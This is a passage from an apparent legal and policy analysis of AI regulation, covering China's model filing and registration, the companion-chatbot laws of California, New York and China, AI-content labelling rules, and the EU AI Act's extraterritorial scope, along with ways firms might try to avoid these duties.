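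Article 21 applies the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws contain no penalty, authorities can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A suspension could easily cost a popular app more than a fine.

### Filing and registration, step by step

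Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the regulator. Read literally, this does not cover public services that cannot influence opinion. A firm might argue that its tool for removing photo backgrounds is one of these, but it could not make that argument for a chatbot that discusses the news.

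Firms now either file a model or, through a lighter process, register a product built on a filed model. The article does not mention these two routes, but the regulator describes both in its periodic notices. The latest is 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November.

A provider starts with the local office of the internet regulator. If it offers its own model, the national office completes the filing. If its product "directly calls" a model that already has a filing, through an API or otherwise, the local office registers the product. Once the product is live, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently in the product or on its details page.

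The main evidence in a filing is the provider's own security assessment. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks to test for and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The provider must ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

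The regulator's notice does not list the documents required for registration, so local offices decide the details. The applicant must at least identify the filed model, since it must later display the model's name to users.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, companies in Beijing had filed 216 models, more than anywhere else in China. Less experienced offices may well take longer. Registration should be quicker than filing because it does not go through the national office.

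| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A provider with its own model | A provider whose product directly calls a filed model |
| Office that completes it | National | Local |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registration, the lighter route, is catching up with filing. In 2025 there were 446 filings and 330 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which also gives the year-end totals above. In the first ten months of 2026 there were 497 new filings and 520 new registrations. The figures for September and October alone are a less reliable guide to the trend, because local offices announce registrations in batches. Beijing announced 106 at once in November, according to a headline carried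 by 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a business news report.

### A fine-tuned model, sold to companies and then to consumers

Suppose the tuner in the hiring chain is a Chinese company. It downloads an open Chinese model that already has a filing, fine-tunes it on CVs and sells the result to employers. A year later it launches an app that helps job seekers write applications.

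The Measures do not apply while the tuner is training the model, although China's personal information law covers the CVs. They also do not apply to the first sales, as long as only the employers' own staff use the model. They do apply if an employer puts the model on its careers page to answer applicants' questions, because the employer is then offering a generative service to the public, and the tuner may also be a provider if it supplies the model through an API. The tuner could forbid public use in its contracts, but the Measures do not specify whether such a ban would protect it.

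The tuner owes the full set of content, data and security duties from the day the app opens to the public. It should complete its assessment and filing before then, because a live app has to display its filing number. At Beijing's average processing speed, it should apply at least two months ahead.

It is less clear whether the tuner can rely on the original developer's filing. The notice does not mention fine-tuning. It allows registration for products that "directly call" the abilities of a filed model, and a fine-tuned model is arguably a different model. Its parameters have changed, so the original developer's test results no longer describe how it answers. The tuner could reply that most of the model's abilities still come from the filed version, and that the notice also covers calls by "other means". Treating the tuned model as a different one seems the better reading, because a filing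 is meant to show that a particular model answers acceptably. A firm in this position would be unwise to launch without asking its local office.

| What the consumer app runs on | Likely route |
|---|---|
| The filed model, through its developer's API, with added instructions | Registration |
| An unchanged copy of the filed model on the tuner's own servers | Probably registration |
| A fine-tuned copy of the filed model | Probably a new filing |
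| An open model that nobody has filed | Filing |

On this reading, China is much stricter on small modifications than the EU is under its one-third rule, because a few hours of fine-tuning might require a new filing. Firms therefore have a reason to adapt models with written instructions and document search instead. But both are also cheaper than fine-tuning, so the growth in registrations doesn't show that firms are avoiding the full review.

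### Selling only to businesses

A laboratory that sells only to businesses can stay outside the Measures and still owe duties under China's older rules on synthetic content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that these rules, in force since January 2023, also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind another firm's service. These suppliers must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A laboratory that sells a voice-generation model to a video platform may therefore have to file, even if it never deals with the public.

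Laboratories also have a commercial reason to file voluntarily. A customer can register a consumer app fairly easily if the underlying model has a filing. Otherwise, the customer has to take the model through the full review itself, possibly without knowing what data the laboratory used. A laboratory that refuses to file therefore risks losing customers with public products to a competitor, which would make L large in the inequality from the first section.

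The exclusion matters most for powerful models that a laboratory uses only internally. If a Chinese laboratory had built the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, the Measures would never have required an assessment, although the break-in could still have breached other Chinese laws.

### Building on a filed model

Registration simplifies the entry procedure but doesn't reduce the duties that follow. A company whose app calls somebody else's model is still a provider and is responsible for illegal content. It can't retrain that model, so if the app produces banned text, the company has to filter the output, ask the developer to fix the model, or switch to another one.

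A firm could use this route to evade its duties by fine-tuning a model and telling the local office that it calls the original unchanged. This would be hard to detect from outside, because users would see the same model name and number either way. The office could compare the app's answers with those of the original model, but ordinary instructions also change how a model answers, so it would probably have to inspect the firm's servers.

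### Enforcement against unfiled services

In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against abuses in AI applications. Its stated targets included companies that had not filed or registered as required. The regulator published the results of the first phase on 6 July. Authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to the summary in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm 植德律师事务所.

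That is over six times the 2,200 services that had completed either route by the end of October. But the campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The published total shows that enforcement was extensive, but it does not separate these problems from missing filings, so it is unclear how many firms had skipped the procedure. Some of those firms may not have known about it.

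During the campaign, Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store. This could be more effective than occasional penalties, because an unfiled app that fails the check never reaches the store's customers, but a firm can still offer the same service on a website. Authorities also removed nine open datasets that broke the rules, so enforcement can reach at least some companies that publish material for other developers.

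The digest's summary includes no action against a firm that served the public while claiming to sell only to businesses, or against one that registered a fine-tuned model as unchanged. Either practice could exist without appearing in these figures. The second phase concentrates on false information, impersonation, harm to minors and similar abuses, which may leave less time to pursue missing filings.

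### Services from abroad and Apple's Chinese partner

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, even if the company or its servers are abroad. Under Article 20, when a service from outside the country breaks the rules, the regulator tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking the service. A foreign company without staff or assets in China therefore mainly risks losing access to the Chinese market. A foreign company that invests in a service inside China must also comply with the country's foreign investment law.

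Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have banned Chinese users or restricted their access, and are unlikely to obtain clearance, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026). The Measures may not be the main cause, since American AI companies also have political and security reasons to stay out of China.

Apple sells too many phones in China to do the same. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States and elsewhere in autumn 2024. Outside China, the features draw partly on models from OpenAI and Google. Those models are not available in China, so Apple reportedly held talks with Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent about replacing them, and it has announced that it will use Alibaba's Qwen models alongside its own.

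On 15 July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi. Apple still needed further approvals. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relays a report that the industry ministry later granted separate permits for adding Alibaba's models to iPhones. According to another headline carried by 第一财经, Apple completed a further filing in November that extended the service to its tablets and laptops. At least for services built into devices, a filing seems to cover only the uses it names, so a firm cannot assume that one filing will clear its whole product range.

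Apple began a trial for developers on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* that the public version would put Qwen inside Siri but leave out the newest version of Siri. On 2 December the public launch was still due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

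Apple restructured because of AI regulation, but it did so to comply. It changed its supplier and accepted the duties. It still had to file despite working with Alibaba, since the service appears on the regulator's list under Apple's own product name. The filing was probably needed because Apple still runs some of its own models on the phone.

Apple mainly lost time. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that "compliance costs" had caused the delay, not slow development. He also called the partnership a "structural concession" by Apple, which gave up some control over its product in China. There was no obvious damage to Apple's sales, however. Its revenue in Greater China rose 21% in the latest quarter, before the features had launched.

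### Why China has no compute threshold

No Chinese law in force uses training compute to decide who must comply. The regulators have not explained this in the Measures, but it may follow from the content duties. A very small model can produce a banned slogan as easily as a large one, and censors care about how many people will read it.

MiniCPM5-1B, a Chinese open model for phones and other devices, has one billion parameters. If training a model of this size took 10 trillion tokens, it would use about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. A phone maker would still need clearance to offer it to the public as a chatbot in China, while a laboratory would not need clearance for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP for its own research.

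Industrial policy may be another reason. The Measures include commitments to support innovation and the sharing of computing resources, and a rule targeting the largest training runs would mainly burden the companies that China wants to catch up with American laboratories.

In March 2024 a group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law with special rules for certain systems, including foundation models that reach "a certain level in aspects such as compute, parameters, or scale of use". The draft gave no numbers, so nobody can tell which models it would have covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cites the draft as evidence that the idea of a threshold has influential supporters in China.

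The Chinese draft's test would have been harder to escape than California's because meeting any one threshold would have been enough, while California requires both high compute and high revenue for the heavier duties. A company that distilled a small model to reduce its training compute could still have come under the draft's special rules once enough people used the model. A laboratory that kept a large model in-house, and so had few users, could have come under them because of the model's compute or parameters. The draft was an academic proposal, and China has not adopted it.

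In October 2025 China's legislature added a clause on AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026 (植德律师事务所, *人工智能月刊*, 2025). The clause states general policy and contains no threshold. Separate rules for human-like chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, are again based on the kind of service people use.

China is still preparing a general AI law. On 31 July 2026 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up this work, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. If the law included a threshold like the scholars', Chinese laboratories could for the first time owe safety duties for models they never offer to the public.

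## Companion chatbots and AI labels: duties on what the user sees

A company can sell a companion chatbot without training a model by renting a language model from a laboratory, writing a character for it, storing each user's past conversations and putting the result in an app. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, applies to the company that runs the app, not to the laboratory. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and neither training compute nor revenue affects who must comply.

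### California: what the chatbot is capable of

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. An operator is anyone who makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California.

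If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anybody without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, it must also report its crisis referrals to the state every year.

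Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Enforcement therefore depends less on a public agency than under New York City's hiring law. But the user has to show an injury, so an operator that omits a required notice may pay nothing if the omission harmed nobody.

The law excludes bots "used only" for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, are excluded if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce answers likely to stir the user's emotions.

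A retailer's customer service chatbot could lose its exclusion from companion chatbot rules if customers can also discuss personal matters with it, such as a divorce. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the bill became law, warned that the bill could cover a business chatbot with an incidental social use, such as a "study buddy" on a learning platform. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects some cases to depend on subjective judgements.

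General assistants are probably covered if they remember their users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, states that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Their makers market them for many tasks, but both use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. A company could invoke the productivity exclusion, but it would be hard to show that people use ChatGPT "only" for work. Because the test is what an assistant can do, users get the same protection even if they only want help with a spreadsheet.

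A maker could take an assistant outside the definition by removing its memory and making its answers less personal. That would be closer to compliance than to avoidance, because it would weaken the user attachment that worried the legislature.

### Adam's Law and the operators that exclude children

Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

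Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections for children. If an operator admits children, it must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, switch off long-term memory by default, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. The chatbot may not simulate romantic interest in a child or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

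An operator that identifies and excludes children owes much less. It only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). The legislature thus offers a lawful way to avoid the other duties, and a firm that really keeps children off its service isn't defeating the law's purpose. The same can't be said of a firm that merely writes "adults only" in its terms. California's proposed age-check regulations would reject both self-declaration and terms of service as sufficient when the user's device sends no age signal.

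The daily limit also makes one form of product splitting less useful. It covers all companion chatbots "under the operator's control", so a firm can't give a child two more hours by moving a second character into another app. But the law has no clause on affiliates, so a sister company running the other app could argue that it is a separate operator.

The same omission affects audits. Operators whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous year don't need an independent child-safety audit until 2032. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in its own $500 million test, but Adam's Law mentions only the operator's. A large company could therefore put its chatbot in a small subsidiary and claim the later deadline, although a prosecutor might reply that the parent also makes the chatbot available. The first audits aren't due until 2029, so nobody has yet had a reason to try this.

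For the first six months of 2027, California's chatbot statutes will apparently contain no specific duty to keep sexually explicit material from a known minor, though other laws will still apply. This gap seems to be a drafting accident. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors when it takes effect, which Eichen and Leong say is 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July.

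### New York's two definitions

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and is much narrower. Its definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers only systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The statute joins these features with "and", so a firm could argue that removing the unprompted questions takes its chatbot outside the law.

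The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a general assistant sold as a work tool has a good case for exemption even if thousands of people confide in it. The California Broadband & Video Association, a cable industry group, wanted California to adopt this definition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the group opposed another chatbot bill because it considered SB 243's definition too broad.

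A covered operator must have a protocol for suicidal users. It must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026) sets out.

A second law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, closes much of this gap for minors. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) will apply to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That definition covers nearly every general assistant. The law includes the older definition of a companion as one example, but not its exclusions, such as the one based on marketing.

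It has narrower exemptions instead. A customer-service or productivity bot is exempt only if its sole purpose is customer service or productivity and it is "unable to respond" on other topics. An assistant that can discuss any topic fails this test, however its maker advertises it. Tools for a company's internal use are also exempt.

The law lists twelve "unsafe" features, including claims to be human, flattery, and using health information the user shared more than twelve hours earlier. An operator may offer these features only to users it has checked are not minors, so an operator that doesn't check must remove them for everyone. Each breach can cost up to $25,000. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, finds it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins (quoted in LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Firms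 may respond to that vagueness by excluding minors altogether.

New York also requires courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would prevent recovery. It voids contract clauses that shift an operator's liability to someone else in exchange for access to its products.

### China: ongoing emotional interaction

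China's rules for human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply alongside its general rules on generative AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them as covering services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public. The December 2025 draft did not require the interaction to be ongoing.

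The rules exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these involve no ongoing emotional interaction. A general assistant is therefore exempt when it answers questions but probably covered once it offers a lasting friendship. The product's name does not affect whether it is covered. The rules are less clear about an assistant whose maker never planned a companion function but whose users talk to it every night.

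Providers must assess safety and report to the provincial regulator before launching a covered service or adding a covered feature to an existing one. They must do so again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A provider could avoid the later assessment, but not the first, by splitting a service into several small apps. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services.

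The highest fine the rules specify is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. As under the general rules, an order to stop the service is the greater threat.

### Moving a romantic character out of the companion app

Suppose a firm runs a companion app whose most popular character acts as the user's romantic partner. To escape the companion rules, the firm removes the character from the app and offers it elsewhere. The results given for this example are interpretations of the legal texts.

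| New home | Who runs the product | California | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's general assistant | The firm | Covered | Disputable if the assistant is marketed for work | Covered | Covered |
| A game | The game's publisher | Not covered if the character can discuss only the game | Depends on the three features | Covered if its replies are ongoing and adaptive | Covered if the emotional interaction is ongoing |
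| An unrelated company's app, through an API | The app's company | That company is the operator | That company is the operator | That company is the operator | That company, and possibly the firm |

Moving the character into a general assistant is a poor way to escape these duties. In California, it makes the whole assistant easier to classify as a companion, because the assistant can now plainly meet social needs. In China, the firm would need a safety assessment before adding the feature. The firm has a real argument that the assistant isn't covered only under New York's 2025 law, and advertising the character's romantic side would weaken that argument.

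The game route works best in California, but only if the character becomes much more limited. A character that "cannot discuss" self-harm must refuse to respond when a player mentions it, and the publisher of an excluded game has no duty under SB 243 to refer that player to a crisis line. The exclusion is also technically hard to secure because language models often stray from their instructions. A few transcripts of the character discussing a player's depression could show that the limit doesn't hold.

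A firm can shift the duties most effectively by supplying its character to another company's app through an API. The firm still earns fees, but the other company deals with the user and becomes the operator. If the firm hosts the character and stores its memories of users, while the app only displays the messages, a court might find that both companies make the chatbot available. If the two are affiliates, New York's definitions cover both more easily than California's, because they expressly include an operator's affiliates and owners.

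*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's rules for leaving the regulated party unclear and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That split would suit the API case, where the app's company could handle age checks and crisis messages, and the firm that controls the character could handle its behaviour.

None of the four laws depends entirely on how an individual uses a chatbot. California's definition depends mainly on what the chatbot can do, New York's first law on its design and marketing, New York's second on the kind of answers it gives, and China's on the service provided. Actual use matters mostly for exclusions, such as California's for chatbots "used only" for certain purposes. Operators therefore don't have to read conversations to find out which law applies.

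### What companies have changed so far

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from its chatbots. This is a clear case of age-based withdrawal, but legislation is unlikely to be the whole reason. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the ban to several lawsuits, including one over the death of a teenager, Sewell Setzer III. SB 243 had become law about two weeks before the announcement, but it did not require operators to exclude minors. Adam's Law, which gives operators lighter duties if they exclude minors, was still almost a year away.

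Other companies kept their young users and added controls. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced linked parent accounts and alerts. Meta introduced parental controls and time limits, Google tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini, Snap let parents restrict its chatbot, and xAI launched a children's mode. These announcements look like attempts to reduce harm, lawsuits and bad publicity. Most of those with known dates came before SB 243 took effect, so they can't be used to measure how well operators comply with it.

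The committee's list contains no company that renamed a companion as a game or work tool, or moved one to another firm's app. Such a change could easily go unnoticed, because a company doesn't have to explain why it dropped a character. Firms have also had little time to react to the newer laws, and New York's second law has not yet taken effect.

Redesigning a product around these definitions wouldn't remove liability under older law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer-protection statutes, and those claims don't require ChatGPT to be a "companion". The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* notes that Character.AI and Google have also settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots. The settlements don't resolve how far a company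 that supports a chatbot, but doesn't run it, can be liable.

### Labels that have to travel with the content

A notice inside an app is enough for a conversation, but an AI-generated video can be copied to a website where viewers never see that notice. Labelling laws therefore have to decide who is responsible for the label at each step, from the video's creation to its display on other sites.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, divides duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates content must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on the market received a few extra months to comply. A company that rents a model and sells an image app under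 its own name is the app's provider, but it can use the model maker's marks to meet this duty.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, add duties for platforms and app stores.

| | EU, Article 50 | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Machine-readable mark | Visible label where required, and a mark in the file's metadata |
| Whoever publishes the content | A deployer must disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Any user who posts generated content must declare it |
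| Platform that spreads it | No duty under Article 50 | Check the metadata and add a notice |
| App store | No duty under Article 50 | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require an individual who posts a deepfake for fun to disclose it, because people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers. The generator's hidden mark may still be in the file, but nobody has to show it to viewers. The Digital Services Act lists deepfake labels among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks, but this is weaker than a duty to check every upload.

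A firm could also try to avoid the EU's marking duty by presenting its generator as an editor. Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Correcting a photo's colours easily qualifies, but replacing the person in it does not, even if the product is called an editor.

China's measures also let a provider give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. This exception lets a film studio use an unlabelled image, but it moves part of the duty to the user, who is harder to supervise.

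### How often labels are present

Tests from 2025 suggest that voluntary labelling worked badly. In *Missing the Mark*, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. The other 62% were unprepared for Article 50 but not in breach of it, because it didn't yet apply. The publication Indicator posted about 500 AI-generated images and videos on large social platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

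These tests cover different steps, so their results can't simply be combined. A generator may leave no mark, or a platform may remove or ignore one. If generators marked 38% of images, a platform recognised half of all marked images, and marking and recognition were independent, the platform would label only 19% of images. A duty on generators alone can therefore fail even when many of them comply.

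China's 2026 enforcement campaign gives no compliance rate for labels, because its published total doesn't separate missing labels from other faults.

### What platforms and app stores can add, and at what cost

A platform can label a video from a generator that no authority can reach. Under China's measures, the platform labels content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if neither does but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation. The last category matters most for foreign or uncooperative generators, because taking a screenshot removes the metadata. A label is a poor remedy for some content, such as a sexual deepfake made on a foreign site, which the victim needs the platform to remove.

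Detection also leads platforms to falsely accuse people of using AI. A hypothetical platform receives one million images a day, of which 50,000 are AI-generated. Its detector recognises 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The platform then labels 40,000 images correctly and 19,000 incorrectly, so almost a third of its labels are wrong. Raising the detector's threshold would put fewer false labels on the work of photographers and illustrators but miss more AI-generated images. Calling an image "suspected" makes the error less serious but tells the viewer less.

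China's companion rules require app stores to verify a human-like service's assessment and filing before listing the app, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. This is useful because a few stores are easier to supervise than thousands of developers. Latham & Watkins doubts that the rules apply to providers outside China, but a store inside the country could still refuse a foreign app that has no assessment.

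California's Digital Age Assurance Act instead has a phone's operating system ask for the user's age when they set up an account. The system and the app store then pass an age bracket to each app. The law treats a developer that receives the bracket as knowing the user's age range, so the developer can't avoid duties towards children by choosing not to ask. Small operators also don't have to build their own age checks. But every user gives age information to the maker of the phone's operating system, and adults who share a device with a child may be treated as the wrong age.

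Neither kind of store duty covers services that people open in a web browser. Store checks also take up honest developers' time and give companies such as Apple and Google more power over competitors whose chatbots they list. A store that faces penalties for approving a bad app, but none for rejecting a good one, has a reason to reject doubtful cases.

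## Foreign hosting, excluded territories and company relocation

If the hiring vendor moves its servers from Frankfurt to Virginia, its duties under the AI Act stay the same, because none of the Act's tests of scope depends on where the servers are. Under EU law, where the output is used and whether anyone supplies the product on the EU market matter more than where the servers are, where the developer trained the model or where the company is based.

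Article 2 of the Act contains three relevant tests. The market test covers any provider, wherever it is based, that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market or puts a system into service there. A second test covers deployers established or located in the EU. The output test covers providers and deployers based elsewhere if their AI system's output "is used in the Union".

| What is outside the EU | Effect on duties under the AI Act |
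|---|---|
| The servers | None |
| The training | None on most duties; the copyright duty is disputed |
| The provider's company | Still covered if it supplies the EU market or its system's output is used there |
| The deployer's company | Covered only if the output is used in the EU |
| Both the sales and the use of the output | Not covered, except for deployers based in the EU |

Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers might place servers abroad to escape the Act. This looks like a weak strategy, because an employer in Lyon is still established in Lyon even if its software runs in Virginia. They also describe an American case in which Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply to processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. Moving servers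 can still help a firm in practice, since an authority can't easily inspect a machine in another country.

### Why the EU added the output test

Without the output test, a European company could have avoided the Act by outsourcing. The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives the example of a company in the EU that hires a foreign contractor for a task that a high-risk system will perform. The contractor receives data lawfully collected in the EU, processes it abroad and sends back the result. The system is never sold, put into service or used in the EU, but the result affects people there.

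*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the recital covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article covers output that is used there. Slaughter and May give the example of a piece of AI-generated content that someone makes in India and shares on social media in Europe. The foreign provider is probably outside the Act if intention matters, but if only use matters, it could be covered because a stranger shared the content in Europe.

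The article is binding, and a recital only helps to interpret it. However, the Commission's view is closer to the recital, because it holds that unauthorised use further down the chain is not enough by itself. A foreign vendor that ranks applicants for a French employer can't rely on that view, because it knows where its customer is.

The output test also leaves a gap for model makers, because it covers only AI systems. Suppose an Indian firm ranks CVs for European employers, using a system it built on another company's model. The Indian firm is covered, but the model's maker may not be if it has never supplied the model in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models say that a model first supplied abroad counts as being on the EU market once somebody sells a system containing it in the EU or puts one into service there. In this example, nobody does either. The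 gap matters little for large laboratories that already sell their models in Europe, but it could protect a laboratory that serves only other markets.

### A person or a program between the output and Europe

The hiring vendor in the first section had staff outside the EU read its tool's rankings and send only a shortlist to Europe. Yew and colleagues call such staff a "wrapper" around the AI. They acknowledge that the recital was written with outsourcing in mind, but think a human decision-maker still makes it less certain that an AI system "produced" what reaches the EU.

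The strength of the argument probably depends on how the staff use the ranking. If they forward only the highest-ranked CVs, the software has rejected everyone else, as it does when New York recruiters leave low-ranked CVs unread, and calling the shortlist a human product would be artificial. The argument is much stronger if the staff read every CV and treat the ranking as one factor among several. But reading 1,000 CVs at five minutes each would take about 83 hours per vacancy, which removes most of the reason for buying the tool.

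A firm could use conventional software as the wrapper instead. In Yew and colleagues' example, several AI models outside the EU tag a video's speech, images and sound. A rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the tags into one label, and only that label reaches a European search service. The firm could claim that the label is the output of conventional software.

This is harder to argue because, as Slaughter and May note, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems assess "split architectures" as a whole. The passage concerns risk classification, but an authority that combined the parts to classify risk would have little reason to separate them when deciding territorial scope. Both wrappers remain hypothetical.

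### Training abroad and copyright

The place of training matters mainly for copyright. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns) if they have lawful access to them. Commercial developers lose this permission for any work whose rightsholder has opted out. They might therefore train a model in a country that does not recognise opt-outs, then sell it in Europe.

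The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. Recital 106 of the Act says this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains that this is contentious because copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where the copying happens normally governs it. A developer could fully comply with that law and still be unsure whether it may release the model in the EU. Quintais's paper is a brief from the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support from Meta and Google for the project.

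A publisher enforces copyright by suing, while the AI Office enforces the Act in the public interest. The office monitors whether a provider has met its duties but does not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*.

If a laboratory trains abroad on 100,000 articles whose European publisher had opted out, the publisher may have no copyright claim in Europe over that copying. The AI Office could still object if the laboratory had no policy on opt-outs, or had one that excluded foreign training, but it would not check the articles one by one. The publisher usually has no formal right to complain under the AI Act, which gives that right to companies that build on a model.

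The regulator's position has a weak point, because the words about foreign training appear in a recital and not in the article that creates the duty. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital's wording refers explicitly to the copyright policy. The separate duty to publish a summary of the training material has no such wording, but it applies to any model on the EU market, so a laboratory would have trouble arguing that it could leave out material copied abroad.

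A laboratory could also buy its data from a separate company. Quintais points out that firms which only scrape websites or compile datasets are not model providers, so they do not have the Act's copyright duties. The laboratory, however, still needs a policy and a summary for the finished model.

The EU's Court of Justice is unlikely to settle soon whether EU law can protect works against AI training abroad. In November 2026 one of its advisers, Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the first about generative AI to reach the Court. He advised the judges to reject the two questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Szpunar still discusses training abroad in *Opinion of Advocate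 General Szpunar* (2026), but only as a hypothetical. If the Court follows his advice, it will leave that question open.

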